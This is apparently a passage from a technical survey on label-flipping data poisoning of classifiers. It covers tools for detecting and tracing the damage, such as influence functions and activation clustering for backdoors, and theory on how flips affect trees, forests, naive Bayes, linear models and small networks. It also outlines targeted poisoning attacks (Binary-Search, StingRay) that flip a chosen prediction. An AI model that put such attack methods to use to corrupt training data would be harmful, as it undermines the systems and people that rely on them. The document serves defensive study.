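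Measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its values can mislead when features are correlated. If a forest can tell the classes apart by either of two features, it may lose little accuracy when one is shuffled, so both look unimportant. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that never occur, such as a scan with a large transfer.

Shapley importance divides a single prediction among the features. It averages the effect of adding feature *j* to every possible set *S* of the others:

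φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. Averaging the absolute value of φ_j over many inputs gives a score for feature j across the whole model. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so practical methods sample the sets or, for tree-based models, use the tree's structure.

The definition leaves open how to fill in the unknown features, and this choice can change the result. For a malicious connection and the clean tree that uses only attempts, drawing the unknown values from the whole dataset gives attempts 0.5 and kilobytes 0. Drawing them only from connections that match the known value gives each feature 0.25, because knowing kilobytes is then enough to determine the class. The first method describes what the model uses, while the second also reflects correlations in the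 data, which poisoning can change by adding or altering examples.

The same poison can change the three scores differently. Impurity importance reflects how the tree fits the corrupted labels, permutation importance reflects which features support correct answers on clean data, and Shapley importance reflects which features move the output, whether or not the answer is correct. In the poisoned traffic tree, impurity and Shapley importance would reflect the new splits on kilobytes, but permutation importance hardly would. This disagreement suggests that the model has started to use a feature in a way that doesn't help.

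To summarise a change across many features, analysts often use Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the features by importance in each model and compares the ranks. Without ties, it is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_j² / (p(p² − 1))

where d_j is the change in feature *j*'s rank. It ignores the size of the scores, which can be a serious loss. In the decision trees of Paracha and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels changed the three scores on BotDroid from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.02 to 0.61, 0.20 and 0.18. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. On UNSW-NB15, the scores went from 0.43, 0.29 and 0.22 to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.32. The changes are smaller, but the top two features swapped places by a hair, and the correlation is only 0.5. It is better to report the changes in the scores as well.

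### Geometry of the training data

Label flipping leaves traces in the training set, and looking for them does not require a clean model. Neighbour label disagreement is the share of an example's *k* nearest neighbours that have a different label, averaged over the training set. With *k* = 1, it equals the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts each example's label from all the other examples.

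If the classes are well separated and each label flips with probability ρ, an example disagrees with its nearest neighbour when exactly one of the two has flipped. The expected disagreement rate is therefore 2ρ(1 − ρ), or 18% for ρ = 10% and 37.5% for ρ = 25%. When classes overlap, some neighbours disagree even in clean data, so a high rate doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the labels. If an attacker flips a whole cluster, only the points at its edge disagree with their neighbours, so the rate barely rises.

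This error rate is one of twelve measures of classification difficulty that Ho and Basu proposed in 2002. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for most of the twelve, rescaled where necessary so that higher values mean harder problems.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| F1 | 1/(1 + r), where r is the highest ratio, for any one feature, of the scatter between classes to the scatter within them |
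| F2 | For each feature, the overlap of the two classes' ranges divided by the full range; multiplied over all features |
| F3 | Share of examples inside the overlapping range, for the best single feature |
| L1 | s/(1 + s), where s is the average margin violation of a linear support vector machine |
| L2 | Training error of that linear classifier |
| L3 | Its error on new points placed between pairs of examples of the same class |
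| N1 | Share of examples that a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network linking all examples, joins to another class |
| N2 | r/(1 + r), where r is the total distance to nearest same-class neighbours over the total distance to nearest other-class neighbours |
| N3 | Leave-one-out error of the nearest-neighbour classifier |
| N4 | Nearest-neighbour error on the same kind of new points as in L3 |
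| T1 | Number of single-class spheres needed to cover the data, divided by the number of examples |
| T2 | Number of examples per feature |

These measures respond very differently to label flipping. T2 can't change. L2 rises to about ρ if the classes were separable and the linear boundary stays where it was. F2 and F3 depend on the most extreme values in each class, so a single flip can change them substantially. In the clean traffic data, the two classes' ranges don't overlap on either feature, and both measures are 0. If the label of one scan with 50 attempts is flipped to "benign", the benign range for attempts extends to 50, and every malicious connection with 28 to 50 attempts falls in the overlap.

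Lorena and colleagues note that N1 and N2 are sensitive to label noise, so they are reasonable choices for detecting random flips. But N1 can also be high when a straight line separates the classes, if examples lie closer to the other class than to their own. The neighbourhood measures also require the distance between every pair of examples, or about 240 billion distances for the 692,703 records of CIC-IDS-2017. *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment* (2019) adds that the measures work well on small non-image datasets but less well on large image collections.

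High values on several measures may not be independent evidence. In *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, the correlation between N1 and N3 across many problems is 0.96, so N3 adds almost nothing to N1. The correlation between T1 and N3 is only 0.38. An analyst would learn more from one measure of each kind than from all the neighbourhood measures together.

### Plots of the data

Paracha and colleagues also plotted their datasets using principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a few weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. Such plots can show elongated clusters, outliers and groups of injected points that lie away from the rest.

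Neither principal component analysis nor clustering uses the labels, so flipping every label would leave the components and clusters unchanged, apart from random variation in the fitting. The Birmingham code colours the points by cluster, which would not show the flips, whereas colouring them by label would. Points that are far apart in the full space may also land on the same spot in the plot, and the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that separate the classes. Importance scores are harder to interpret for combined features, because a change in the score for "Feature 1" doesn't show which original measurement the model now uses.

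The group's density plots smooth the distribution of the labels at each poisoning rate, so they can show a change in class balance. If one of two classes makes up a share π of the data and a fraction ρ of all labels flips at random, that class's expected new share is π + ρ(1 − 2π). For π = 64% and ρ = 10%, that is 61.2%. If the classes are balanced, the expected share stays at 50%, so the plot would look the same however many labels had flipped. The plots also can't show which examples flipped or where they lie in feature space.

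### Tracing damage to training examples

The tools so far describe what changed. The most direct way to find which training examples caused a change is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing an example *z*, training again and recording how the error on a chosen test input changes. This works for any classifier, but testing *n* examples takes *n* rounds of training.

Influence functions approximate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from classical statistics to modern machine learning. When training has found the best parameters θ̂, the gradients of the loss over all the training examples balance. Removing *z* upsets the balance, and the parameters have to move until it is restored. The curvature of the average loss, a matrix *H* of second derivatives, determines how far:

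θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The change in the loss on a test example is then approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that removing *z* raises the loss, so *z* was helping. Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients and so tend to have more influence. Influence is also greater along parameter directions that the other examples constrain only weakly. For a flipped label, one replaces ∇L(z) with the gradient under the new label minus the gradient under the old one, and reverses the sign.

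A mean is the simplest case. In the naive Bayes version of the traffic example, one poison connection with 24 attempts raised the mean for the benign class to 10.139. The formula predicts that removing this connection would lower the mean by 0.137, and the actual decrease is 0.139.

Koh and Liang checked the approximation on handwritten digits. Predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. For a small neural network whose training had not finished, the correlation was still 0.86. The method initially failed for a linear support vector machine. Its loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the second derivative does not show how close a support vector is to the corner, and the formula overestimated the influence. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve in the calculation, but not in the training, brought the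 correlation to 0.95.

Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam training set of 4,147 emails, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. A simulated reviewer who checked emails in that order found the flipped labels faster than one who started with the emails the model fitted worst.

The other experiment used a set of about 20,000 hospital patients from which 20 children had been removed, leaving only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The trained model wrongly classified many children in the test set. Inspecting its weights would have missed the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than "child". But for one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential on the prediction as the next most influential training example.

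The method doesn't work directly on decision trees. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) explains that a small change in the data either leaves a tree's splits as they were or changes them abruptly. The traffic tree keeps its split on attempts as long as that split is the better one, and then may switch to kilobytes all at once. The derivative is zero before the switch and doesn't exist at it. Only the values in the leaves change smoothly, so Sharchilev and colleagues hold the splits fixed and estimate how those values would change. Their estimate becomes unreliable when removing an example would have changed the splits, which is often the effect that a researcher studying poisoning wants to measure.

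Leave-one-out retraining also works poorly on groups of poison points. If an attacker inserts 20 near-copies of one example, removing any one of them barely changes the model. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that leave-one-out retraining reliably identified the single most influential example but did poorly at finding the most influential set. Influence functions have a similar limit because they assume that the model changes only slightly. Koh and Liang leave open how large groups affect the model, so their formula is a weak guide at ρ = 25%.

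### Hidden activations

Two further checks apply to networks with hidden layers, and both were designed mainly for backdoors. They rely on the idea that a network arrives at the attacker's label differently for triggered examples than for genuine ones, so the two kinds have different hidden activations.

Activation clustering takes all training examples with the same label, records their activations in the last hidden layer, reduces these to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. A cluster that is much smaller than the other is suspicious. The spectral signature method looks for the direction in which the activations of one class vary most. If *h* is an example's activation vector, μ the class average and *v* that direction, the example's score is

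s = ((h − μ) · v)²

and the highest scores mark the suspects. Both methods need the poison to form a distinct group. A class with two natural subgroups can raise a false alarm, and randomly flipped labels may be too scattered to stand out.

Hidden layers can reveal other kinds of poison too. Koh and Liang changed training images in ways no human could see. Measured in pixels, the changes were less than 1% of the typical distance between an image and its class average. Measured in the network's last layer, they were about as large as the typical distance there.

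### A visual system for finding weak points

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines several of these measurements in one interactive program. The user loads a two-class model and its training data. For each training example in turn, the program simulates an attack meant to flip the model's prediction for that example. The simulated attacker knows everything about the model and can insert training examples but not change existing ones.

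The program includes two attacks, Binary-Search and StingRay. Binary-Search finds the target's nearest neighbour in the opposite class and places a poison point halfway between them. If the model assigns that midpoint to the opposite class, the attack adds it to the training data and retrains the model; otherwise, it tries a point closer to the neighbour. Repeating this pushes the boundary towards the target until the model's prediction for the target changes. StingRay copies a neighbour from the opposite class and randomly alters its less informative features.

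A table lists two measures of vulnerability for each example. The first is boundary distance. The program picks random directions, moves the example along each one in steps of fixed length until the prediction changes, and keeps the shortest distance. Taking the minimum is better than averaging, but it still overestimates the distance when there are many features. Both case studies use logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, so the exact formula for the distance would have been faster and more accurate.

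The second measure is the number of poison points that each attack needs to flip the example. The program marks an example as high risk if this number is below 5% of the dataset, intermediate from 5% to 20%, and low risk above that. A better attack might succeed with fewer points, so the count is an upper limit on the true minimum, and a "low risk" label does not guarantee that the risk is low.

Four linked displays compare the models before and after an attack. One shows accuracy, recall and other scores. Another plots the examples and shows how far each has moved relative to the boundary. A third ranks the features before and after the attack, using weights for linear models and impurity importance for trees. The fourth draws a network of nearest neighbours around the target, the poison points and any other examples whose predictions flipped. The program measures a neighbour's impact on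 another example by retraining without that neighbour and recording the change in the example's predicted probability.

The first case study used 400 images of the digits 6 and 8. Ma and colleagues targeted the image that was hardest to flip with StingRay. Even that one needed only 14 poison images, or 3.5% of the dataset, so every image was in the high-risk band. The attack changed the target's prediction from 8 to 6, flipped no other image and left the performance scores almost unchanged. The neighbour display showed poison points linking the target to two images of the digit 6 across an otherwise empty part of the feature space. The target ended up very close to the new boundary, so a little more data could have flipped it back.

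The second case study used 400 emails, of which 157 were spam. The aim was to find a target email whose attack would also damage the whole filter. Flipping one spam email took 51 poison emails and raised the number of missed spam emails from 16 to 30, lowering recall from 90% to 81%. These counts come from the training emails, so they don't show how the filter would do on new mail. Attacking a different email took only 29 poison emails and lowered recall by 7 points. Ma and colleagues give the poisoning rates as 12.75% and 7.25%, dividing by the 400 original emails. If the total includes the poison emails, ρ is 11.3% and 6.8%.

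In the first of these spam attacks, the displays helped explain the damage beyond the target email. The classifier relabelled more than 20 other emails from spam to non-spam, most of which had been close to the original boundary. The neighbour display showed that five poison emails near the target had the most impact. An expert who worked on the project suggested that an attacker might leave out some of the more distant poison emails. That is plausible but untested, and an impact score calculated by removing one example at a time can underestimate the combined effect of a group.

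Four experts, one of them a co-author, gave favourable opinions in an interview, although one noted that learning to use the program takes a long time. The study did not compare the program with ordinary tools. Computing the poison counts took about 15 minutes for 400 examples, and the plots become crowded above 1,000. The system doesn't cover label flipping, so it would need changes to analyse the Birmingham attacks.

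### The tools compared

| Tool | Suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Any classifier | Changes away from the chosen inputs |
| Class share of the space | Any; best with few features | Gains and losses that cancel |
| Fragment count | Trees, neighbours, networks | Bulges; links outside the slice |
| Boundary distance | Any; exact for linear models | Overestimated by random search |
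| Weight angle | Linear models | Parallel shifts |
| Impurity importance | Trees and forests | Whether a split helps on clean data |
| Permutation importance | Any classifier | Features that can replace each other |
| Shapley importance | Any; costly with many features | Whether the prediction is correct |
| Neighbour label disagreement | Training data | Flips of whole clusters |
| Ho and Basu measures | Small training sets | Whether difficulty is natural or planted |
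| Component and mixture plots | Training data | Label flips, unless coloured by label |
| Label density plots | Training data | Which labels flipped, and where |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any; small datasets | Groups of similar poison points |
| Influence functions | Smooth models | Changes in tree structure; large groups |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Networks with hidden layers | Scattered poison |
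| Poison count per example | Any; small datasets | Attacks stronger than the one tried |

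## How does the same poison act on different kinds of classifier?

Random symmetric label flipping is the easiest poison to analyse. It flips each training label with the same probability ρ, whatever the example's class or features. Since the flips follow no pattern, differences in damage come from the classifiers and the data.

Suppose that a connection with certain features has a probability η of being malicious. After flipping, the probability that its training label is "malicious" is

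(1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

The first term on the left counts malicious connections that keep their labels, and the second counts benign connections whose labels are flipped. Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½), which has the same sign as η − ½ when ρ is below one half. The ideal classifier picks the more likely class at every point, so the flips don't move its boundary. They only weaken the evidence on each side. Where every connection is malicious, 90% of the labels are still correct at ρ = 10%, and 75% at ρ = 25%.

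Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a matching result for any fixed classifier, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. A classifier disagrees with a poisoned label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label has flipped. Therefore

error on poisoned labels = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true error

At ρ = 25%, two classifiers with true errors of 2% and 6% have errors of 26% and 28% on poisoned labels. The better classifier still has the lower error, but the gap has halved, so a small sample is more likely to rank them wrongly. Diochnos proves that a learner choosing from a finite set of rules that includes the true one needs at most 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples to get the same guarantee as with clean labels. That factor is 1.6 at ρ = 10%, 2 at 15%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%.

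We can also use the formula to estimate ρ without a clean model. If a straight line separates the clean data, the best line will disagree with about a fraction ρ of the labels in the poisoned data. This doesn't work for a classifier flexible enough to memorise the flips, because its training error can fall to zero.

Diochnos would call random flipping "noise" and reserves "poisoning" for attackers who choose which examples to corrupt. The results for random flips may therefore not hold for deliberately placed poison. Even random flips can do harm if the training set is too small to average them out, or if the classifier's form prevents it from finding the ideal boundary.

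### Unequal flipping

Flipping one class more often than the other moves the ideal boundary itself. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, describe which points this affects. If malicious labels flip at rate τ₊ and benign labels at rate τ₋, the probability of a malicious label becomes (1 − τ₊ − τ₋)η + τ₋. It crosses one half at

η = (½ − τ₋) / (1 − τ₊ − τ₋)

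If an attacker relabels 20% of the malicious connections and no benign ones, the crossing point is η = 0.625. Even with unlimited data, a classifier that fits the poisoned labels perfectly would accept connections that have a 50% to 62.5% chance of being malicious. No connection falls in that range in the traffic example, because the classes don't overlap. The same attack could do a lot of damage where many connections are hard to classify.

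Wrong labels can also improve a classifier. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, consider errors that mostly affect examples resembling the other class, such as a benign tumour that looks malignant. Near the boundary between classes, labels with these errors may agree with the ideal classifier more often than the true labels do, and a nearest-neighbour classifier can do better when trained on them. Symmetric random flips don't have this benefit.

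### Nearest neighbours

For nearest neighbours, the effect is a matter of counting votes. Suppose that all *k* neighbours of a new input truly belong to its class, and that *k* is odd. The vote goes wrong if more than half of the neighbours have flipped labels, which has probability

Σ_{j > k/2} C(k, j) ρʲ (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* neighbours from *k*. At the three poisoning rates that Paracha tested, this gives:

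| Neighbours | ρ = 10% | ρ = 15% | ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.1% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 10.4% |
| 15 | below 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.7% |

Flipping labels is more likely to reverse the vote when the neighbours' true classes are mixed. At ρ = 25%, the vote reverses 10.4% of the time when all five neighbours are truly malicious, and 38% of the time when three are malicious and two are benign.

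Gao and colleagues show that with *k* = 1 and classes that don't overlap, the error approaches ρ, rather than zero, as the training set grows. If the ideal classifier has an error of 5% and ρ is 10%, their limits put the error for one neighbour between 14% and 18%. If *k* grows with the training set, but more slowly, the error approaches that of the ideal classifier for any ρ below one half.

A larger *k* brings in neighbours that are farther away and may belong to the other class. Cannings and colleagues show that, for large samples with at least five features and smooth class distributions, flipping multiplies the error due to chance in the votes by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², or 4 at ρ = 25%, and leaves the error due to distant neighbours unchanged. The best *k* therefore rises by a factor of (1 − 2ρ)^(−2*d*/(*d*+4)), where *d* is the number of features. With five features and ρ = 25%, the best *k* is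 about 2.2 times as large as on clean data. The error above the ideal would then be about 1.9 times what it was on clean data.

These results explain why nearest neighbours can look either fragile or robust, depending on *k*, but they rely on the label flips being scattered. For arbitrary corruption, the guarantees in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) depend on how spread out the corrupted points are.

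### Decision trees

If a share *p* of the examples in a tree node are malicious, the Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Random flipping changes *p* to (1 − 2ρ)*p* + ρ, and the impurity becomes

(1 − 2ρ)² · 2p(1 − p) + 2ρ(1 − ρ)

The second term is the same for every node, so it cancels out of a split's gain, which is the parent's impurity minus that of its branches. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016) use this in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* to prove that flipping shrinks every split's gain by the same factor, (1 − 2ρ)². They print half the correct constant, but this doesn't affect the result. The factor is 0.64 at ρ = 10%, 0.49 at 15% and 0.25 at 25%. With enough data, the split that was best on clean labels therefore remains the best.

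Entropy, another common impurity measure, doesn't have this property. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which 30% of a node's examples are malicious. One split produces two equal branches with malicious shares of 10% and 50%. The other sends 30% of the examples to a branch that is 1% malicious and the rest to one that is 42% malicious. On clean data, entropy favours the second split because one branch is nearly pure. At ρ = 40%, that branch is no longer nearly pure, and entropy favours the first split. The same calculation already gives a reversal at ρ = 10%, though by a very small margin. Ghosh and colleagues found such reversals rare in simulations.

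In a finite sample, chance can also change the order of splits, even with Gini impurity. The number of examples needed to keep two splits in their clean order grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and with the inverse square of the difference between their clean gains. Splits with nearly equal gains are therefore the most likely to swap, and a swap at the top of a tree changes everything below it. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates changes in a tree's structure from changes in the values at its leaves. *REALITrees* (2026) discusses how label noise similarly enlarges the set of trees that fit the data almost equally well. This happens because, by the error formula, noise shrinks the differences in error between trees. At ρ = 25%, a tree whose true error is two points above the best is only one point above it on poisoned labels.

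A tree can keep the best splits and still grow too far. If 10 labels flip in each class of the traffic data, each branch of the split on attempts is still 90% one class, so a tree that stops there classifies all 200 connections correctly by their true labels. If it keeps growing until its leaves are pure, it memorises the false labels, as in the earlier traffic example.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a tree also stops in the right place if it splits only when the gain is positive. This holds with unlimited data, where flipped labels are equally common on both sides of any further split. In a finite sample, the shares of flipped labels on the two sides almost always differ slightly, so almost any split has a positive gain and the tree keeps growing. With a single feature and thresholds midway between examples, a fully grown tree makes the same predictions as a one-nearest-neighbour classifier,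 so its error on well-separated classes also approaches ρ.

The extra splits change feature importance in a predictable way. Take two balanced classes that one split separates perfectly on clean data. After flipping, that split removes (1 − 2ρ)²/2 of the initial impurity of ½. If the tree grows until every leaf is pure, the split's share of the total importance is (1 − 2ρ)², and the share that comes from fitting false labels is

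1 − (1 − 2ρ)² = 4ρ(1 − ρ)

This is 36% at ρ = 10%, 51% at 15% and 75% at 25%. Random flips are unrelated to any feature, so the extra importance tends to spread over many features. Those with many distinct values have an advantage because they offer more thresholds for isolating an example. Importance could therefore become much more evenly spread, even though the features carry the same information as before.

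Requiring larger leaves prevents much of this. If a leaf's position doesn't depend on the labels, its majority vote goes wrong as often as a nearest-neighbour vote of the same size. A pure leaf with 15 examples would get the wrong label 1.7% of the time at ρ = 25%. Ghosh and colleagues' general bound is quite cautious, requiring 33 examples for the same reliability. But training uses the labels to choose the leaves and can group flipped examples together, which makes errors more likely than the 15-example calculation implies. In Ghosh and colleagues' checkerboard experiment, a minimum of 50 examples per leaf seemed to be enough at ρ = 30%.

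Small trees can also fit false labels if the training search is thorough enough. At ρ = 5%, the true rule agrees with only about 95% of the labels, so any tree that does better on the training set must be fitting some of the flipped labels. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reports that a heavily optimised tree had higher training accuracy than the true rule at ρ = 5% and above, while still performing well on new data.

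### Random forests

A forest reduces the mistakes that differ from tree to tree. If each tree's output has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation *r*, the average of *N* trees has variance

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N

With 100 trees, this is 0.11σ² for *r* = 0.1 and 0.51σ² for *r* = 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues use this formula to explain why forests often perform better than single trees when data is limited. Adding more trees doesn't reduce the first term, which reflects the mistakes the trees share.

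Resampling alone doesn't make the trees different enough to outvote a flipped label. Each resample contains about 63% of the training examples, so most of the trees are trained on any particular flipped example. Fully grown trees trained on it reproduce its false label, so the forest usually does too. The forest is more likely to classify new inputs nearby correctly. Because each tree considers different features, the region around the flipped example that gets the false label has a different shape in each tree. An input a short distance away may fall inside that region in only a minority of trees, and the other trees outvote them.

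Averaging across trees works less well when few features are informative. *REALITrees* notes that when only two of 20 features matter, some trees in a forest can miss the signal entirely by chance. If a tree considers four random features at each node, there is a 63% chance that neither informative feature is among them at a given node. The tree then splits on an irrelevant feature, and flipped labels can influence which one. Averaging also can't correct unequal flipping, which biases all the trees in the same direction.

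The theory therefore doesn't show that forests are more robust than other classifiers in every setting, and neither do experiments. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found forests much more robust than linear models to flips of up to 20%, but *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found a forest less robust than a support vector machine.

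### Gaussian naive Bayes

Flipping changes all the numbers in a naive Bayes model. The class shares move towards one half, as described for the density plots. If the classes are balanced, a share 1 − ρ of each labelled group still belongs there, and the rest comes from the other class. The distance δ between the class means for a feature shrinks to (1 − 2ρ)δ. If both classes had variance σ² on that feature, the new variance is

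σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)δ²

In the traffic example, poisoning at ρ = 10% moves the mean numbers of attempts from 10 and 50 to 14 and 46. If the standard deviation was 5 in each class, it rises to 13. If the model uses only the number of attempts, the boundary stays at 30, halfway between the means, but the model becomes much less confident about connections on either side.

Flipping labels can turn the boundary when there are several features. When the variances are equal, naive Bayes is a linear classifier that gives each feature a weight of δ/σ². After flipping, the weight is (1 − 2ρ)δ / (σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)δ²), so the features that separated the classes best lose the most weight. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 8 apart on one and 1 apart on the other. The weights are 8 and 1 on clean data but 0.95 and 0.73 at ρ = 10%, which turns the boundary by 31 degrees.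 If the features are independent and normally distributed within each class, the error rises only from about 0.003% to 0.03%, because few examples lie near either boundary.

The naive Bayes boundary turns because the method treats the features as independent, even though mixing the two classes makes them correlated within each labelled group. Linear discriminant analysis, a related method, accounts for correlation but assumes both classes have the same variances. Cannings and colleagues prove that its boundary stays parallel to the ideal one when the classes are normally distributed and there is enough data. But the boundary almost always shifts if the classes are unbalanced.

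They illustrate this with two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data. The class means are −1 and 1 on one feature, and the standard deviation is 1. At ρ = 30%, 79% of the examples labelled as the rare class belong to the common one. By their formula, the boundary moves from 1.10 to 2.02, and the error rises from 7.0% to 8.6%. Recall on the rare class changes much more, falling from 46% to 15%.

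Gaussian naive Bayes does much better on the same data because it gives each class its own variance. The variance of the group labelled as the rare class rises from 1 to 1.65, which widens its curve and largely offsets the shift in its mean. The main boundary ends up at 1.07, and the error stays close to 7.0%. The size of this offset depends on the numbers in the example, so it doesn't show that naive Bayes is robust to label flips in general.

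### Linear classifiers

Flipping labels can shorten a linear classifier's weight vector or change its direction. Shrinking the weights and the constant by the same factor changes the scores but leaves the boundary in place. A change in direction moves the boundary, so some inputs change class.

Which of these happens depends on the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and let *z* be the classifier's score multiplied by the true label, so that *z* is positive when the classifier is right. Random flips change the expected loss at a point from φ(*z*) to

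(1 − ρ)φ(z) + ρφ(−z)

If φ(*z*) + φ(−*z*) is a constant *c*, this equals (1 − 2ρ)φ(*z*) + ρ*c*, so the same classifier minimises both the clean and the poisoned loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) extends work on such symmetric losses to reduce the effect of noisy labels.

The simplest symmetric loss is 1 − *z*, known as the unhinged loss. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) explain that when the weight vector's length is limited, the best one points in the direction of the average of *yx*, the label times the features. Flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't change its direction. Long and Servedio also construct clean data that a line can separate perfectly but on which this method misclassifies half the examples, so robustness to flips doesn't make the classifier accurate.

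Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *z*), which is not symmetric. It is zero for correct scores beyond 1, but it grows the farther a flipped example lies on the wrong side. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives an example with three points on a line, at 5, 10 and 11, of which only the last is positive. On clean data, the boundary lies at about 10.4. At ρ = 30%, it moves to 8.0 and misclassifies the point at 10. With a steep score function, flipped copies of the distant point at 5 would incur a large penalty. With a gentle one, separating 10 from 11 reduces the loss very little. Misclassifying the point at 10 allows a total expected loss of 2.47, while no boundary that classifies all three points correctly gets below 2.52.

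Strong regularisation can prevent this turning or shifting. In a support vector machine, it corresponds to a low cap *C* on the weight α of each training point. If *C* is low enough, every point lies inside the margin with α = *C*. The hinge loss is then 1 − *z* for every point, and *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows that the solution is the same as that of the unhinged loss. With balanced classes, the weight vector points from one class average to the other.

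In the traffic example, the difference between the class averages already points in the right direction. The averages are (10, 40) and (50, 10), and the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them is 4*a* − 3*v* = 45. At ρ = 10%, the averages move to (14, 37) and (46, 13), but the bisector stays the same. Where the class averages are a poor guide to the boundary, strong regularisation still limits the effect of the poison, but the classifier is poor even without it.

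The logistic loss, which logistic regression uses, can turn the weight vector even further. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove this for a broad class of convex losses, using only four examples. Boosting methods such as AdaBoost, which combine many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, minimise losses of this type. All four examples are positive:

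- one at (1, 0), far from the boundary
- two at (γ, −γ), close to it
- one at (γ, 5γ), also fairly close if γ is small

The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all four examples correctly. But adding a flipped copy of the first example means that a large first weight raises the loss. Training can then lower the loss by keeping the first weight small and increasing the second, which raises the margin of the example at (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it lowers the margin of each of the two at (γ, −γ). Eventually those two, half the examples, are misclassified. For the logistic loss with ρ = 25% and γ = 0.05, the best weights are about 1.27 and 2.15, which point 59 degrees away from the correct direction.

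The theorem covers any ρ between zero and one half, but the data that cause the failure depend on the loss and on ρ. It proves that a small amount of random flipping can be disastrous, but not that such data are common. Stopping training early or limiting the total size of the weights doesn't rule out the failure. The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss because that loss has a corner, but the three-point example shows that flips can also harm classifiers trained with it.

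Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear form of the classifier causes the failure. They train decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the same data, with the same kind of loss and a similar boosting procedure, and these classifiers recover the ideal predictions at any ρ below one half. The argument is convincing because a tree, unlike a linear classifier, can lower its confidence at the distant point without changing its scores elsewhere.

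The same distinction explains why support vector machines have a mixed reputation. Cannings and colleagues prove that a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which allows a curved boundary, approaches the ideal classifier as the data grow, even when labels are flipped at random. The proof requires bounded features and regularisation that weakens at a suitable rate as data are added. Under further conditions, the bound on the speed of convergence is the same as for clean labels. That bound ignores constant factors, so a poisoned model may still need considerably more data.

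The perceptron's basic training rule changes the weights whenever the model misclassifies an example, and stops when there are no mistakes left. If flipped labels make the data impossible to separate with a line, training never stops on its own. The final boundary then depends partly on which examples the model saw last, and a flipped example with large feature values can move it a long way.

### Small neural networks

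A neural network with hidden layers can respond to the same flips in two stages. At the start of training, it gives the two classes roughly equal probability on most inputs, so under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each example pushes the output towards its label about equally hard. Flipped examples push the wrong way. If a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped, the average push keeps its direction but is 1 − 2ρ times as strong as on clean data. The network therefore learns the true pattern first, but more slowly than it would on clean data.

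The push from each example is proportional to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. Suppose ρ = 10% and the network assigns a probability of 90% to the true class of every example. A correctly labelled example then has a gap of 0.1, and a flipped one has a gap of 0.9. There are nine times as many correct labels, so the pushes balance, and changes that affect all the examples of a class equally can't reduce the loss any further.

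The loss can still fall if the network treats individual flipped examples differently from their neighbours. A network with enough hidden units can do this, and with further training it starts to memorise the false labels. A network with very few hidden units may not be able to, in which case it stays near the balance point. Learning the true pattern and memorising the false labels can overlap, particularly when the true pattern is complicated or some correctly labelled examples are unusual.

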